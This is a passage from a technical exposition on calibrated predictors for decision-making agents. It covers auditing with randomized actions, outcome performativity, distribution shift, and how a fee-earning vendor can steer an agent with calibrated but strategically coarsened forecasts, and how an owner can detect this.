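Compared with the best response, the robust rule loses 2% of utility on the real bicycle data and 4% on the housing data, but gains 5% and 7% in the best response's worst case. If the real data and the worst case were the only two possibilities, the robust rule would be better only when the worst case had a probability above about 37% for bicycles and 45% for housing. Those are high probabilities for constructed cases that no real change in demand or prices need resemble. The housing test is also easier than it looks. Going from the middle to the highest level of investment adds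 at most 0.135 to the return and 0.15 to the cost, so the agent is effectively choosing between two actions. For an owner who can have the predictor patched, decision calibration is better because it makes the extra caution unnecessary.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

After the owner adds the option of handing jobs over, the agent never edits a busy database, so its logs will never contain evidence that such edits are safe 60% of the time, however long it runs. Every action the agent does take may still deliver its predicted value, so the logs may contain no sign of a problem.

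The remedy is to let the agent choose partly at random and record the probabilities. Let e_a(x) be the probability that the agent takes action a in case x, and let A be the action it takes. For any event S,

E[1[x in S] · 1[A = a] · (y_a − p_a(x)) / e_a(x)] = E[1[x in S] · (y_a − p_a(x))].

The two sides are equal because the random choice doesn't depend on the outcome, and 1[A = a] has mean e_a(x) in each case. The left side uses only outcomes the agent saw. The right side is the weighted bias an auditor wants, and S can be the selection event of any rule, including one no agent has used yet. The method fails if e_a(x) is zero anywhere in S, so it can't correct for selection in the logs of an agent that always followed a fixed rule.

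When the agent rarely departs from its rule, each departure has to represent many cases, so the audit takes a long time. Suppose the agent follows its rule 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. Auditing two actions and two coordinates involves four comparisons, so by the earlier formula, measuring each bias to within 0.02 takes about 6,300 outcomes. The agent rebuilds only 5% of the databases it would normally edit, so it has to work through about 127,000 of those databases to see 6,300 rebuilds. At 100 databases a day, that takes three and a half years. A tolerance of 0.05 reduces this to about 1,000 rebuilds and 200 days.

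The experiments also cause more jobs to fail. If rebuilding fails 20 percentage points more often than editing on those databases, 6,300 experimental rebuilds cause about 1,270 extra failures. Experimenting more often gives the answer sooner, but the number of failures stays the same. The owner should run the experiments on copies where she can. Where she can't, and a failure would be irreversible, she may have to leave this part of the predictor unchecked.

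Unequal probabilities make the estimate noisier, because an outcome observed with probability 0.01 counts a hundred times. This is why the model-free estimates for the simulated refugees were so noisy.

### Decisions that change the outcome

People sometimes act on predictions in ways that change the outcome. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) gives the example of American schools that predict which students will fail to graduate. If a school gives a student a 30% chance of graduating, finds him a tutor, and he graduates, the prediction looks wrong even if it was right about what would have happened without the tutor. An audit after deployment will therefore find bias where acting on the predictions helped students most.

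Retraining on the new outcomes may not help, because the model could learn that students like this one usually graduate, and the school would then stop finding them tutors. Researchers call a model performatively stable if retraining on the outcomes it brings about leaves it unchanged. Kim and Perdomo cite a 2021 proof that such a model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one available.

They solve this by predicting the outcome separately for each decision. Let p*(x, a) be the true probability of a good outcome for a person with features x after decision a. The database agent's pair of predictions already has this form. They assume that decisions affect outcomes only through this function. Under this assumption, a decision about one student can change whether he graduates, but not his past test scores or which students enrol. The assumption fails if people alter their features to get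 a better prediction, or if the school has so few tutors that helping one student means neglecting another.

Under this assumption, they extend omniprediction to decisions that change outcomes. For every utility in a given class, the best response to the predictor does nearly as well as any rule on a list of competitors, where each rule is judged by the outcomes it would cause. The utilities may conflict, as when one user wants accurate forecasts and another wants as many graduates as possible. If the predicted average utility is within ε of the truth for the best responses to the predictor and for every competing rule, then by the earlier one-line comparison the agent falls short of any competitor by at most 2ε.

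A standard model may not be enough. For example, half of all cases are type +1 and half are type −1, and the agent chooses +1 or −1. The outcome is good 70% of the time if the choice matches the type and 30% otherwise. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects of the type and the choice will predict 50% for everything, because neither has any effect on its own. That prediction is calibrated but doesn't help the agent choose. Under the competing rule "match the type", the model predicts a 50% success rate but the true rate is 70%, so the predictor fails the test on that rule and the algorithm corrects it.

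The algorithm repeats such tests and corrections on the order of 1/ε² times. Each correction may depend on the agent's current best response, and therefore on the current predictions for every action. If the program called the previous predictor once for each action, the number of calls would be multiplied by the number of actions at every step. With two actions, it would reach 2^100 after 100 corrections. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by updating the predictions for all the actions together.

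They train on cases whose decisions were drawn uniformly at random. One such dataset is enough to evaluate every competing rule without deploying any of them, by the reweighting argument above. The number of cases needed grows polynomially with 1/ε and the number of decisions, and only with the logarithm of the number of competing rules and utilities, but their summary of the theorem doesn't give the exponents. They leave open the problem of learning from ordinary records, in which somebody chose the decisions for a reason.

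### A different mix of cases

The cases may change while the rule and the outcomes stay the same. In the earlier example of the agent with the repaired predictor and no option to hand jobs over, suppose another team takes over all the simple databases. The agent now edits tangled and busy ones, with an average predicted safety of 49% and an actual safety of 40%. The underestimate on simple databases had been offsetting this overestimate. The owner can detect the change in cases without any outcomes by tracking how often each type of case and each prediction occurs.

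Kim and Perdomo show how to prepare for such shifts. The builder lists the shifts she considers possible, describing each by a weight ω(x), the new frequency of a case divided by its old frequency. Here the weight is 0 for simple databases and 4/3 for the rest. The average utility under the new mix equals the average of ω(x) times the utility under the old mix, so she adds these weighted utilities to the tests. The resulting predictor works under every shift on the list, and its user doesn't have to know which one has occurred. Their bound on the predictor's size grows with the square of the largest weight, so allowing for a type of case to become ten times as common multiplies the bound by 100.

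This doesn't cover a shift that the agent causes. If customers start sending harder jobs because the agent did the easy ones well, the builder would also have to predict how customers respond to the agent.

### A predictor whose maker has other aims

When a constant forecast doesn't favour editing, a vendor who earns a fee for each in-place edit can earn more by revealing part of what it knows. Suppose three quarters of the databases are quiet, with true values (0.5, 0.9) for editing and rebuilding, and a quarter are busy, with (0.9, 0.3). The constant forecast is (0.6, 0.75), so the agent would rebuild every database and be safe 75% of the time. If the vendor revealed everything, the agent would edit only the busy quarter and be safe 90% of the time.

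Instead, the vendor releases (0.66, 0.66) for all the busy databases and a random half of the quiet ones, and (0.5, 0.9) for the remaining quiet ones. These predictions are fully calibrated, since both actions are safe 66% of the time in the mixed group. The agent breaks ties in favour of editing, so it edits 62.5% of all databases. Its choices are safe 75% of the time, the same as with the constant forecast, so the vendor keeps the whole benefit of the information.

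Tang and colleagues connect this to Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone with private information can influence a rational listener by committing in advance to a scheme for revealing it. They prove that every such scheme corresponds to a fully calibrated, possibly randomized predictor, and vice versa. A vendor whose predictor must be fully calibrated therefore still has as much influence as the informed party has over a rational listener in that theory.

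The algorithm searches for such a predictor through a game between two players. One picks the predictor that maximizes the provider's benefit minus penalties for bias, and the other raises the penalties on the selection events with the most bias. After many rounds, the provider releases a random mixture of the predictors picked. With a single recipient, the provider does almost as well as one who knows the true distribution and uses the same class of predictors. The proof requires a number of examples that grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million at ε = 0.01 before constants and logarithms. The provider's aim may be benign, as when an electricity company forecasts strain on the grid to encourage people to save energy.

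A tolerance for bias gives the provider more room to influence the agent's choices. Tang and colleagues describe a recipient who chooses between two actions that are equally good when the true probability is 0.5. Predictions slightly below and slightly above 0.5 both have a tiny bias, but they lead the recipient to choose different actions. In the database example, suppose the audit accepts a weighted bias of 0.01 on each event. The vendor can then overstate the safety of editing in the mixed group by about 0.015, understate the safety of rebuilding by as much, and add more quiet databases to the group. The agent edits 67.5% of all databases and is safe 73% of the time, which is worse than with the constant forecast. An agent that uses a smooth best response is harder to influence in this way.

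An audit of the agent's selection events can't reveal the original scheme, because the predictor has no bias on those events. An owner who can tell quiet databases from busy ones should check the quiet ones separately. For these, the vendor's predictions average 0.58 for editing and 0.78 for rebuilding, but the true figures are 0.5 and 0.9. She can also test the competing rule "edit the busy databases and rebuild the quiet ones", for which the predictions imply a safety of 75% and the actual figure is 90%. Submitting the same database twice may expose a predictor that randomizes, but a vendor could avoid detection by choosing the half according to something irrelevant, such as the spelling of the database's name. If the owner can't tell quiet databases from busy ones, she needs a second source of predictions to find out what the first one left out.
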